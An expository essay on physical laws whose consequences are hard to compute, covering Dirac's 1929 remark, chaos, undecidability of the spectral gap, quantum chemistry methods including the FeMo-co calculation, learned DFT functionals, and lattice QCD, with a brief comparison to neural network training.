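# Known governing equations with intractable consequences in physics, chemistry and neural network training

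## Knowing a law without being able to work out its consequences

A governing equation determines how a system behaves or changes, given its starting state and surroundings. For decades, physicists and chemists have trusted the governing equations for the electrons in a molecule, the strong force inside atomic nuclei and the flow of water. But much of what they want to know in each of these fields is still intractable, meaning that nobody can compute it accurately enough with the time and machines available. Training an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, may be another case. Engineers write the training rule in full, but they mostly find out what it produces by running it.

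### Dirac's remark of 1929

The best-known statement of this problem is in the English physicist Paul Dirac's paper "Quantum Mechanics of Many-Electron Systems", published in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* on 6 April 1929, when quantum mechanics was less than four years old. Dirac wrote that physicists now completely knew the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry", and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". In the next sentence, which is quoted less often, he asked for "approximate practical methods of applying quantum mechanics" that could explain the main features of complex atoms "without too much computation".

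The evidence for so broad a claim was thin at the time. The historian Ana Simões gives as background the 1927 work of Walter Heitler and Fritz London, who used quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms form a stable molecule, the easiest one to treat.

The rest of Dirac's paper supplied one of the approximate methods he wanted. Electrons are identical, and a quantum state of several electrons must change sign when two of them swap places. Dirac treated these swaps as quantities in their own right and showed that, to a first approximation, they affect the energy in the same way as a simple coupling between the electrons' spins. This coupling has the form $-\tfrac{1}{2}V(1+\boldsymbol{\sigma}_1\cdot\boldsymbol{\sigma}_2)$, where $V$ measures the strength of the exchange and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}_1$ and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}_2$ represent the two spins. Physicists could use it to estimate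 how an atom's energy levels group together without solving the full equation.

Dirac ignored relativity because he thought it mattered only for fast particles and so was unimportant for atomic structure and ordinary chemistry. This is a little surprising, since he had found the relativistic equation for the electron himself, in January 1928 according to Gottfried's *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* (2010). He was wrong about heavy atoms. *Does chemistry need more physics?* (Saue, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that an electron in the innermost orbital around a nucleus of $Z$ protons moves at about $Z/137$ of the speed of light. For gold, with 79 protons, that is 58 per cent, enough to raise the electron's effective mass by about a fifth and pull its orbital inward. Without relativity, Saue writes, gold would have the colour of silver, mercury would not be liquid at room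 temperature, and a car with a lead battery would not start. He also describes a 1975 calculation by Bagus and colleagues in which gold atoms came out slightly bigger than silver atoms without relativity and smaller, as they really are, with it. More computing with the uncorrected law would not have fixed that error, so a failed prediction can be due to the law itself as well as to the arithmetic.

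Some philosophers reject the phrase "the whole of chemistry". IAI's *Chemistry is not explained by quantum mechanics* argues that chemistry and quantum mechanics describe molecules in ways that are not fully compatible, and treats Dirac's remark as representing the opposite view. This dispute does not affect the narrower claim that, given the nuclei and the number of electrons, the equation fixes the energies a chemist can measure.

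### Law, conditions and consequence

The phrase "we know the equation" can hide how much else an answer needs. Take Newton's law for $N$ bodies that attract each other by gravity:

$$m_i \frac{d^2\mathbf{x}_i}{dt^2} = -G\sum_{j\neq i} m_i m_j \frac{\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j}{|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j|^3}$$

The left side is the mass of body $i$ times its acceleration, and the right side is the sum of the pulls of all the other bodies. The law is the same for a moon, a comet or a cluster of stars. Calculating an orbit also requires the masses and the initial conditions, which are the position and velocity of every body at one moment. Many problems also need boundary conditions, which describe the surroundings, such as the shape of the pipe that a fluid flows through.

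Kiefer (2014), in *On the Concept of Law in Physics*, takes the distinction between laws and initial conditions from Eugene Wigner's Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963). Wigner thought this sharp distinction was the surprising discovery of Newton's age, and remarked that the laws are "precise beyond anything reasonable" while we know almost nothing about the initial conditions. In an extract that Brading and Castellani (2009) reprint in *Classic texts*, he called the distinction an artifice, because people attribute the complicated part of the world to accident and so leave a part where simple laws can hold. On this view, a law can be short because the complexity is in the initial conditions. Dirac argued similarly in a 1939 lecture, according to Farmelo (2009) in *Paul Dirac, a man apart*. He said that equations of motion with a trivial starting state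 could never account for a universe as intricate as ours, and he looked to random quantum jumps in the early universe for the missing complexity.

Whether an equation is intractable depends on which consequence someone wants to know and how accurately. For example, three stars under gravity will have the same total energy in a billion years as they have today, which we can know without a computer. Predicting where each star will be by then may be hopeless, even though the law and the conditions are the same.

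### Four causes of intractability

A closed-form solution is a finite formula that gives the answer without step-by-step calculation. Such a formula describes the orbits of two bodies under gravity (ellipses, for planets), but generally not those of three. Henri Poincaré showed around 1890 that the usual way to find a formula, identifying enough quantities that stay constant, fails for three bodies.

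Whether a problem has an exact formula does not determine how much computation its answer takes. For three bodies, a computer can take the positions and velocities, calculate the forces, move each body a tiny distance and repeat. Over a short enough time, a laptop can give the orbits to more digits than anyone could use. Even the two-body problem needs some numerical calculation. A formula gives the shape of the ellipse, but finding the planet's position on it at a given date requires solving Kepler's equation, $M = E - e\sin E$, where $M$ grows steadily with time, $e$ measures how elongated the ellipse is, and $E$ is the angle that locates the planet. $E$ has no finite formula in ordinary functions, but a pocket calculator can find it in a few rounds of guessing and correcting. In contrast, Karl Sundman found an exact infinite series for the three-body problem in 1912, but it converges too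 slowly to be useful for computing orbits.

Helium poses the same difficulty in quantum mechanics. Saue explains that the repulsion between its two electrons prevents an exact solution; without it, the problem would separate into one-electron problems that physicists can solve. Niels Bohr's older model of the atom had put helium's energy at −3.605 hartree, the atomic unit of energy. Egil Hylleraas used the new theory to calculate −2.895 in 1928 and −2.9037 a year later. In 2007 Nakashima and Nakatsuji reported the energy to 40 digits, leaving out relativity, and their value agrees with Hylleraas's five digits of 1929. Physicists would have very few results if they accepted only exact solutions. Saue quotes Richard Mattuck's joke that the number of bodies needed to make a problem unsolvable has fallen from three in Newtonian mechanics to two in relativity, one in the quantum theory of light,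 and zero in modern field theory, which cannot be solved even for the vacuum.

A more serious obstacle is that the computing resources required can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Recording the state of $N$ classical particles takes $6N$ numbers, three for each position and three for each velocity. Quantum states can't be recorded particle by particle, because the Schrödinger equation, the governing equation of quantum mechanics, treats all the particles' coordinates jointly. The simplest quantum object has two basic states, up and down. $N$ of them have $2^N$ joint arrangements, and a general state needs a separate number for each arrangement. Three objects need 8 numbers, fifty need about $10^{15}$, and three hundred need about $2\times10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A thousand times more memory makes room for only about ten more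 objects. These figures are for storing a general state by brute force, and approximations need far less memory when the state has structure they can exploit.

Chaos is the growth of tiny differences in the starting state until two runs under the same rule no longer resemble each other. One of the simplest examples is a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole part, and repeats. If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3001, after twelve steps the first is at 0.8 and the second at about 0.21. The rule has a closed-form solution: after $n$ steps, the number is the fractional part of $2^n x_0$, where $x_0$ is the starting value. But someone who knows $x_0$ to only four decimal places can't use the formula to predict the number beyond thirteen or fourteen steps. Each further decimal place extends the prediction by three or four steps.

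Here we lack information about the initial conditions, which a faster computer does not supply. Kiefer stresses that determinism does not imply predictability, and that most systems in nature are chaotic, including one as simple as a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another). He says the motion of the planets and asteroids can be predicted for about four million years at most.

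Finally, there are questions that no algorithm can settle, however long it runs. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) gives an example from the physics of materials. The spectral gap is the energy difference between a quantum system's lowest state and the next one up. The paper considers square grids of identical particles, each interacting only with its neighbours, where three finite matrices specify the interactions completely. The undecidable question is whether, as the grid grows without limit, the gap stays above some fixed size or the energy levels run together into a continuum.

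The proof ties this to the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question in general. For every whole number $n$, Cubitt and colleagues wrote down interactions that give a gap of at least 1 if a universal computer halts on input $n$, and no gap if it runs forever. Any procedure that decided the gap would therefore decide halting. They designed the interactions so that the lowest-energy state contains the computer's whole run as a superposition of its time steps, with a small energy penalty for halting. The penalty from a single run becomes negligible relative to the size of the grid, so they laid the runs along a tiling pattern that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes. This tiling has room for many copies of runs of every length, so the penalties add up.

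Some of these systems look gapless on every grid up to a certain size and then abruptly acquire a gap of 1. No algorithm can compute in general where the switch occurs, so extrapolating from simulations is risky. But Cubitt and colleagues list several major limits to the theorem. It concerns infinite grids, since the gap on a finite grid can be found by a finite, if very long, calculation. The models are "highly artificial", and the proof did not establish that the behaviour survives small changes to the interactions. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the result to chains of particles, where the undecidable behaviour seems to be fragile, according to *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026). When a chemist or an engineer is stuck on a calculation, undecidability is the least likely of these explanations.

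### Getting an answer anyway

When a governing equation has no exact solution, a computer can often simulate the system by applying the equation in small steps or on a finite grid. Physicists call this a first-principles calculation if it starts from the governing equation and uses no number fitted to the result it predicts. Simulations usually leave something out. Dirac, whose first degree was in electrical engineering, called the choice of approximations the engineer's main problem in a 1980 lecture quoted by Farmelo, and insisted that the neglected terms must be small and have little influence on the result. In chemistry, he left most of the work of choosing approximations to others. His 1930 textbook contained little on applications, and *Paul Dirac and Early Quantum Theory* records that he wrote an extra chapter on approximation methods for the Russian translation at the request of Dmitri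 Ivanenko, a Soviet physicist.

An effective law is a simpler rule for averages or other large-scale quantities that can be used without tracking every part of the system. A litre of air contains about $2.5\times10^{22}$ molecules in chaotic motion, but its pressure can be calculated from its temperature and density with a simple formula. In the doubling example, nobody can follow a single run for long, but for almost every starting number the long-run average is one half. Effective laws have their own conditions, which are easy to forget. Kiefer gives the example of the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder tends to increase, and notes that it seems to depend on particular boundary conditions of our universe. Someone who derives an effective law from the governing equation can say where it should stop working, but they can't learn this just by fitting a formula to data.

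The remaining option is to measure the outcome, for example by casting the alloy and bending it or putting the wing in a wind tunnel. This works without knowing the equation, but the result holds only for the case tested, and applying it to another case requires a law of some kind. Measurement can also be slow and expensive, which is why people use the alternatives. An alternative may not always exist, because some processes may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method much shorter than running them will find the outcome.

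### Training a neural network

An artificial neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. A language model has billions of them or more. It takes in a stretch of text, converted to numbers, and gives out a probability for each word that might come next. Training is the process of setting the parameters. The computer begins with random values, takes a batch of examples from the data, and calculates the loss, the number that training reduces, which measures how badly the network does on its data. It then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch. A long training run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. In its simplest form the update rule, the formula that changes the parameters at each step, is

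$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the list of all parameters at step $t$, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction.

That line serves as the law. The conditions are the random starting values, the data and their order, the design of the network, and the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as $\eta$ or the width of the network. The consequences of interest are how low the loss will go and what the trained network will be able to do. Researchers have a complete record of the conditions, which no astronomer or chemist has, but they still learn most of the consequences by training the network and observing the result. For them, simulating the system is the same as measuring it, and doing so takes computer time. How many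 of those training runs a better theory could make unnecessary depends partly on whether this is a case of the kind Dirac described and, if so, which cause of intractability applies.

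## Electrons in molecules and solids

Dirac's remark applies most directly to the electrons in a molecule, and chemists have worked on their equation for almost a century. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons, so chemists usually treat them as fixed and solve for the electrons around them. In units where the electron's mass and charge equal 1, the Schrödinger equation for $N$ electrons is

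$$\left[-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\nabla_i^2-\sum_{i,A}\frac{Z_A}{|\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{R}_A|}+\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{|\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{r}_j|}\right]\Psi=E\,\Psi$$

The three sums are the electrons' kinetic energy, their attraction to the nuclei (nucleus $A$ has charge $Z_A$ and position $\mathbf{R}_A$) and the repulsion between each pair of electrons. The wave function $\Psi$ depends on the positions and spins of all the electrons jointly. The lowest possible $E$ is the ground-state energy. Chemists can work out a molecule's shape and the energy of its reactions from how this number changes as the nuclei move.

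### The repulsion term

Without the repulsion, the bracket would be a sum of identical one-electron parts, $h_1+h_2+\dots+h_N$. A product of one-electron functions $\varphi_a(1)\,\varphi_b(2)\cdots$ would then solve the equation if each function satisfied $h\varphi=\varepsilon\varphi$, and the total energy would be the sum of the $\varepsilon$'s. Adding and subtracting such products makes the wavefunction change sign when two electrons swap places, as required, and leaves the total energy unchanged. Each repulsion term depends on the positions of two electrons, so no such product can solve the full equation.

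How much work this causes can be counted. Chemists describe a molecule with a finite set of $M$ orbitals, one-electron functions that can each hold one spin-up and one spin-down electron. A configuration is one way of placing the $N$ electrons in them. If half the electrons have each spin, the number of configurations is

$$n=\binom{M}{N/2}^2$$

Within the chosen orbitals, the exact wave function is a weighted sum of all the configurations. Finding the weights means finding the lowest eigenvalue of a matrix with one row per configuration, and the corresponding eigenvector. A water molecule has 10 electrons. In a modest set of 24 orbitals, there are 42,504 ways to place the five spin-up electrons and as many ways to place the five spin-down electrons, which gives about 1.8 billion configurations. Their weights fit in about 14 gigabytes of memory. Two water molecules have 20 electrons in 48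 orbitals, which gives about $4\times10^{19}$ configurations, and storing their weights would take about 340 million terabytes.

This intractability is exponential, but the number of configurations can overstate the difficulty of a calculation. A pair of water molecules has 24 billion times as many configurations as one molecule, yet if the two are a metre apart, their total energy is just twice the energy of one. The number of configurations measures the work required by the most naive method, which includes every configuration. Most of quantum chemistry consists of finding out which ones a calculation can ignore.

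### Approximations and their costs

The Hartree-Fock method, from around 1930, keeps the product form and replaces the repulsion by an average. The computer starts with guessed orbitals, calculates the average cloud of charge they produce, solves a one-electron equation for an electron moving in that cloud, and repeats this with the new orbitals until they stop changing. The result misses the way electrons avoid each other from moment to moment, which chemists call correlation. For helium it gives an energy of −2.8617 hartree instead of −2.9037. This error is 1.4 per cent, or 26 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), the unit in which chemists compare reactions. They usually aim for an error of 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy. Even a 1 kcal/mol error in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate at room temperature by a factor of about five.

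Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wave function with the electron density $\rho(\mathbf{r})$, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point. The density is a function of only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn justified this replacement in 1964. *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (2012) states their theorem as a one-to-one correspondence between the ground-state density and the external potential, which in a molecule comes from the nuclei. The density therefore determines everything else about the system.

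The usual proof takes a few lines. Suppose that two different potentials $V$ and $V'$, with ground-state energies $E$ and $E'$, had the same ground-state density. The ground state for $V'$ is not the ground state for $V$, so using it with $V$ must give too high an energy:

$$E<E'+\int (V-V')\,\rho\,d\mathbf{r}$$

The same argument with the potentials swapped gives $E'<E+\int (V'-V)\,\rho\,d\mathbf{r}$. Adding the two gives $E+E'<E+E'$, which is impossible. It follows that the ground-state energy can be written as

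$$E=\min_\rho\left\{\int V\rho\,d\mathbf{r}+F[\rho]\right\}$$

where $F$, the universal functional, is a rule that turns a density into a number, and is the same for every molecule and solid. Nothing in the proof says how to calculate $F$. By definition $F[\rho]$ is the lowest kinetic plus repulsion energy of any $N$-electron state with density $\rho$, so working it out exactly means searching through the wave functions that the method was supposed to avoid.

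In 1965 Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham made this practical by calculating the largest parts of $F$ from a set of imaginary electrons that don't repel each other but have the same density as the real ones. The rest is the exchange-correlation functional, which has to be approximated. The simplest version, the local density approximation (LDA), treats each point of a molecule or solid as if it were part of a uniform gas of electrons with the same density. Better functionals also use the slope of the density, and "hybrid" ones mix in part of the Hartree-Fock energy. In *The computational complexity of density functional theory*, Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete (2013) report that the search has produced hundreds of functionals, and they call the result a "semi"-first-principles method. That label is fair for the many functionals that contain numbers fitted to data.

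Coupled cluster theory goes back to the wave function and adds correlation to a Hartree-Fock starting point $\Phi_0$:

$$\Psi=e^{T_1+T_2+T_3+\dots}\,\Phi_0$$

Here $T_1$ moves one electron at a time into an empty orbital, $T_2$ moves two together, and so on. Expanding the exponential produces terms such as $\tfrac12T_2^2$, in which two pairs of electrons move independently. A calculation that stops at $T_2$ therefore still includes configurations with four or six displaced electrons, and it gives two distant water molecules exactly twice the energy of one. The CCSD(T) version solves for single and double moves in full and estimates the triple ones. Chemists often call it the gold standard when one configuration dominates the wave function.

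| Method | Growth of cost with size $N$ | Cost of doubling the system |
|---|---|---|
| DFT with simple functionals | $N^3$ | 8 times |
| Hartree-Fock and hybrid DFT | $N^4$ | 16 times |
| CCSD(T) | $N^7$ | 128 times |
| All configurations (water to two waters) | exponential | 24 billion times |

A CCSD(T) calculation that takes an hour with a straightforward program would thus take more than five days for a molecule twice the size. Chemists can often reduce this time with "local" coupled cluster programs, which skip most pairs of electrons that are far apart because such electrons have little influence on each other's motion. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, timed one such program on chain-shaped hydrocarbons of 20 to 120 carbon atoms and found that the running time grew almost in proportion to the length. For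 shorter chains, where measurements exist, the error per carbon atom stayed constant. They also report a calculation on a fragment of photosystem II, part of the machinery of photosynthesis, with thousands of electrons on a few processor cores.

### How accurate: the band gap

Solids are a harder test because a crystal has no natural boundary that limits how many electrons a calculation must include. The band gap of a solid is a range of energies that none of its electrons can have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, and experimenters can measure it accurately.

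LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more, usually making it too small. Even the exact functional would leave part of this error, because the energies of the imaginary electrons don't exactly give the true gap. A slower method called GW calculates how the surrounding electrons weaken, or screen, the repulsion between any two. Its computing time grows roughly as $N^4$. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev published a benchmark of GW in *Physical Review Letters*. A quick version still missed some gaps by 20 per cent or more. Their full version, which repeats the calculation until its results stop changing, was very close for some crystals but off by about 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

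Those numbers date from 2006, and later versions of the method that treat screening better are more accurate but take more computation. Still, diamond has only one element and two atoms in its repeating unit, and Schrödinger had published his equation eighty years before those calculations.

### What the hardness proofs cover

*Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) gives strong reasons to think that no functional can be both accurate and quick to compute for every system. If so, further searching will not find a functional that removes the difficulty with DFT entirely.

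Schuch and Verstraete's argument uses a class of problems called QMA. A quantum computer can quickly check a proposed solution to these problems, but computer scientists believe that even a quantum computer can't always find one quickly. The corresponding class for ordinary computers is NP. Schuch and Verstraete started from a grid of interacting spins whose ground-state energy was already known to be as hard to find as anything in QMA. They converted it step by step into the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the sites of a square grid and two electrons on the same site raise the energy. To do this, they placed an extra spin between two neighbouring spins and held it nearly fixed with a strong magnetic field, so that the neighbours could interact only through it. The magnetic fields at the sites of the final model encode all the details of the original problem.

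They then showed that electrons obeying the ordinary Schrödinger equation behave like this model if the potential has the right shape. If an ordinary computer could compute $F$ quickly, it could also quickly find the lowest energy over all densities, because that search has no false minima to get stuck in. It could then solve every problem in QMA in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), which hardly anyone thinks is possible.

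The result is about the worst case. The construction needs a magnetic field that can be set separately at every site, which the molecules chemists study don't have. It also requires an energy error that shrinks as the number of electrons grows, but chemists usually accept a fixed error. Schuch and Verstraete point out that DFT remains highly successful in practice. In an appendix they prove that Hartree-Fock is NP-complete, among the hardest problems in NP, yet chemists run Hartree-Fock calculations every day. Such a theorem rules out a method that always works, but chemists can't use it to predict whether a particular molecule will be difficult.

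### The nitrogenase cofactor

The molecule chemists most often cite as too difficult to calculate exactly is the iron-molybdenum cofactor, or FeMo-co, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphurs and a carbon. It is the part of the enzyme nitrogenase where bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Its many unpaired electrons have a large number of possible arrangements with nearly the same energy. The standard simplified model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. With 58 electrons of one spin and 55 of the other, that allows about $4\times10^{35}$ configurations.

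This made FeMo-co a favourite target for quantum computing. A quantum computer could hold the model's wave function in 152 qubits, one for each combination of orbital and spin. Phase estimation could then read out the energy in a number of operations that grows only polynomially with the size of the molecule. But phase estimation needs a starting state that resembles the ground state. If $S$ is the overlap between the two, each attempt finds the ground-state energy with probability $S^2$, so the machine must repeat the procedure about $1/S^2$ times.

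Lee and colleagues examined whether this amounts to an exponential advantage over ordinary computers. They calculated $S^2$ for the best single configuration in iron-sulphur clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms. It fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms, to about $10^{-7}$ for FeMo-co, which would mean about ten million repetitions. The main alternative is to start with an easier problem and slowly change it into the real one. In a simplified model of the smallest cluster, the time this took varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the easier problem chosen. A good start therefore requires a good approximate solution from an ordinary computer, and if ordinary computers can find one efficiently, they may be able to find the energy efficiently too.

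They concluded that nobody has yet found evidence for an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry. This claim covers only ground-state energies in typical molecules, and it leaves room for smaller speed-ups, which could still be valuable. They also allowed that the amount of computation ordinary computers need may be polynomial, "even if impractically large".

In January 2026 some of the same researchers announced that they had solved the standard FeMo-co model on ordinary computers. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) attributed the earlier failures to the way chemists had described the problem. Previous calculations made spin-up and spin-down electrons share the same orbitals, and one of the better ones was still about 63 kcal/mol from the answer. When they gave the two spins different orbitals, each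 low-energy state turned out to be fairly simple, with one dominant configuration. The difficulty was the number of candidates. The iron atoms' spins can point up or down in 35 relevant patterns. For each pattern there are 18 ways to distribute the electric charge over the iron atoms, and each of three leftover electrons can occupy any of five orbitals, which makes $35\times18\times5^3=78{,}750$ starting points.

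They ran a Hartree-Fock calculation from every starting point, kept the best 24 solutions for each spin pattern, and ranked the resulting 840 with coupled cluster. They then narrowed the candidates in stages, using a more computationally demanding method at each stage. For the finalists they used coupled cluster with excitations of up to four electrons at once and, as an independent check, the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which compresses the wave function by limiting how strongly its parts can be entangled. The two energy estimates were −22140.4111 and −22140.4101 hartree, a difference of 0.6 kcal/mol. They cautiously put the error at 1.25 kcal/mol.

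Neither method reached that energy directly. The lowest value DMRG computed was almost 9 kcal/mol too high, and the final figures come from extrapolating the trend as the calculations grew larger. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that no formal theory supports the extrapolation, so the main evidence for it is that two different methods agree. The DMRG part took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. Avoiding the extrapolation would take about 4 billion, which they convert to 23 hours of ideal use of Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. A recent estimate for a hypothetical quantum computer is 8.6 hours. Their work would also help the quantum computer, because the simple states they found have an overlap of up to 0.45 with the low-energy states, enough to reduce ten million repetitions to a handful.

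The solution is for a model whose total energy no one can measure. The model leaves out most of the orbitals, the motion of the atoms and all but a crude version of the surrounding protein. Even within the model, at least two spin patterns tie for the lowest energy to within the error. With 404 orbitals, Zhai and colleagues could run only a less computationally demanding method, whose relative energies can be off by about 5 kcal/mol, more than the 1.6 kcal/mol between the states it has to order. How the enzyme splits nitrogen is still unknown. Researchers had taken FeMo-co's complexity as a sign that ordinary computers could not handle it. The count of configurations is still $4\times10^{35}$, but if the result holds up, the standard model became tractable mainly because researchers had a better idea of what its states look like.

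### Functionals and forces learned from data

Since 2025 chemists have also had neural networks trained on the results of very large numbers of calculations. One is Microsoft's Skala, described in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It serves as the exchange-correlation functional and leaves the rest of the DFT calculation unchanged. Skala has 385,217 parameters, which is very few by the standards of modern AI. Earlier functionals that need similar amounts of computation use the density point by point, while Skala also passes information between points and can therefore learn effects that depend on a wider region.

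The functional's neural network was trained on about 400,000 energy differences. Most were calculated to CCSD(T) accuracy, and many were the energies needed to separate a small molecule into atoms. Training had two stages because a functional must also work inside the loop that searches for the density. The network first learned from fixed densities supplied by an older functional, and then, more briefly, from densities it produced itself.

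On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 test sets for molecules without transition metals, the current version of Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol. The best established hybrid in the comparison has an error of 3.2 kcal/mol and takes several times longer to evaluate. On 183 atomization energies of molecules where one configuration dominates, Skala's average error is 0.92 kcal/mol, within chemical accuracy. Adding 17 molecules in which several configurations compete raises the average to 1.23 kcal/mol, which implies an error of about 4.6 kcal/mol on those 17. The training data had no atomization energies for such molecules because CCSD(T) is unreliable for them.

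Skala also does poorly on problems where approximate functionals make an electron repel itself, with an average error of 12.7 kcal/mol, compared with 8.7 for the best hybrid. Its training set includes only minimal data on transition metals, and it performs about as well on them as existing functionals do. Luise and colleagues expect more data to help, but note that producing reliable data for strongly correlated molecules is an unsolved problem. The ranking method used for FeMo-co might supply some of that data, and Zhai and colleagues suggest combining such calculations with machine learning.

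A different approach is to leave out the electrons and train a network to predict the energy and forces directly from the positions of the atoms. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Meta and its academic partners built for this purpose. It holds more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements. The calculations took 6.6 billion processor-core hours, or about 750,000 years on a single core, mostly on Meta servers that would otherwise have been idle. Each calculation took an average of 47 core-hours. A trained network can replace further calculations of the same kind in a small fraction of the computing time.

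When the networks compare different shapes of the same molecule, the better ones agree with DFT to within about 0.1 kcal/mol. They do much worse when the atoms stay in place and only the electrons change. Networks trained on the full dataset have errors of 5.7 to 10 kcal/mol for the energy gap between two spin states of the same structure, and about 3 to 8 kcal/mol for adding or removing an electron. Their inputs include the total charge and spin, but not where in the molecule these are located. Larger networks reduced the spin-gap errors by only about a quarter, and Levine and colleagues doubt that size alone will fix them.

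Many of the networks also ignore direct interactions between atoms more than about 6 ångströms apart (roughly four carbon-carbon bonds), so they can badly miscalculate the electrical attraction between two separated ions. For one small network, the error rose from 0.5 kcal/mol inside that range to 4.5 outside it, although a newer network kept the error outside it to 0.7. All of these errors measure disagreement with DFT rather than with experiment. The OMol25 calculations used the same hybrid functional that has an average error of 3.2 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, so a network that reproduced the dataset perfectly would also reproduce that functional's errors.

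## The strong nuclear force computed on a lattice

Physicists who compute the strong nuclear force on a lattice can estimate most of their error from the calculation itself, because they can reduce each approximation step by step and see how the answer changes. Chemists, by contrast, usually learn how wrong an approximate functional is by comparing it with experiments or a slower method.

The strong force binds quarks into protons, neutrons and other particles, which physicists call hadrons. Its theory, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), describes the quarks and the gluons that carry the force between them. Dürr, Fodor and colleagues (2009), in *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*, write its law in one line:

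$$\mathcal{L}=\bar\psi\,(\gamma_\mu D_\mu+m)\,\psi-\frac{1}{2g^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,F_{\mu\nu}^2$$

Here $\psi$ is the quark field, $m$ the quark mass, $A_\mu$ the gluon field and $g$ the strength of the force. The $\gamma_\mu$ are fixed matrices from Dirac's equation for the electron, and $D_\mu=\partial_\mu+A_\mu$ measures how the quark field changes from point to point, including the effect of the gluon field. The strength of the gluon field is

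$$F_{\mu\nu}=\partial_\mu A_\nu-\partial_\nu A_\mu+[A_\mu,A_\nu]$$

The law of electromagnetism looks almost the same, but there $A_\mu$ is an ordinary number at each point, so the last term, $A_\mu A_\nu-A_\nu A_\mu$, is zero. In QCD, $A_\mu$ is a 3×3 matrix, because quarks come in three "colours", the strong force's version of electric charge. The term remains because the order of multiplication matters for matrices. Physically, it means that gluons themselves carry colour and act on each other.

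As a result, the force is weaker at short distances and high energies, and stronger at long distances and low energies. CERN Courier's *How strong is the strong interaction?* (2026) gives the coupling, $\alpha_s=g^2/4\pi$, as 0.118 at an energy of 91.2 GeV, about a hundred times the energy of a proton at rest. At this energy, physicists can write a prediction as a series in powers of $\alpha_s$ and work out the first few terms by hand, because higher powers shrink quickly: the square of 0.118 is only 0.014 and the cube 0.0016. Below about 1 GeV, a range that includes the proton's rest energy of 0.94 GeV, the coupling is close to 1, so higher powers are no smaller than lower ones and the series breaks down.

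### Sampling the fields on a grid

Quantum theory gives each measurable quantity as an average over all configurations of the fields. In 1974 Kenneth Wilson proposed calculating this average on a grid, or lattice, of points in space and time. Lattice calculations use imaginary numbers for time, which makes it behave like a fourth direction of space. Each configuration then has the weight $e^{-S}$, where the action $S$ is the sum of the Lagrangian density $\mathcal{L}$ over the grid. The weights for a magnet at a fixed temperature have the same form, so physicists can use sampling methods from statistical physics.

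The quarks live on the points of the grid. The gluon field becomes a 3×3 matrix on each link between neighbouring points, which gives the change in a quark's colour as it moves along the link. A trip around the smallest square of the grid multiplies four of these matrices. If the product, $U_\square$, is the identity matrix, the gluon field has no strength there. Wilson's action adds up the departures from the identity over all squares:

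$$S_{\text{gluon}}=\frac{6}{g^2}\sum_{\square}\left(1-\tfrac13\,\mathrm{Re}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,U_\square\right)$$

A grid of 64 × 64 × 64 points in space and 128 in time has about 33.6 million points and, at four links per point, about 134 million links. Each link carries a matrix with eight independent numbers, so the average is an integral over about 1.07 billion variables. If we tried every combination of just two values per variable, the number of evaluations would have more than 300 million digits.

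The quarks add to the computation because integrating over the quark field, which physicists can do exactly, leaves the determinant of a matrix with one row for each combination of point, colour and spin component, or about 400 million rows in this example. This determinant multiplies the weight of each configuration. Early calculations treated it as a constant, an approximation called "quenching". According to Dürr and colleagues, a thorough calculation of the hadron masses took almost 20 years even with this shortcut, and it agreed with experiment only to within about 10 per cent.

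To sample the configurations, a Monte Carlo calculation starts from one of them, changes it slightly, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes each configuration appear in proportion to its weight. The average over $n$ independent configurations has a statistical error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of variables. A few thousand samples can therefore be enough to estimate an integral over a billion variables, without the exponentially large memory needed to store a general quantum state.

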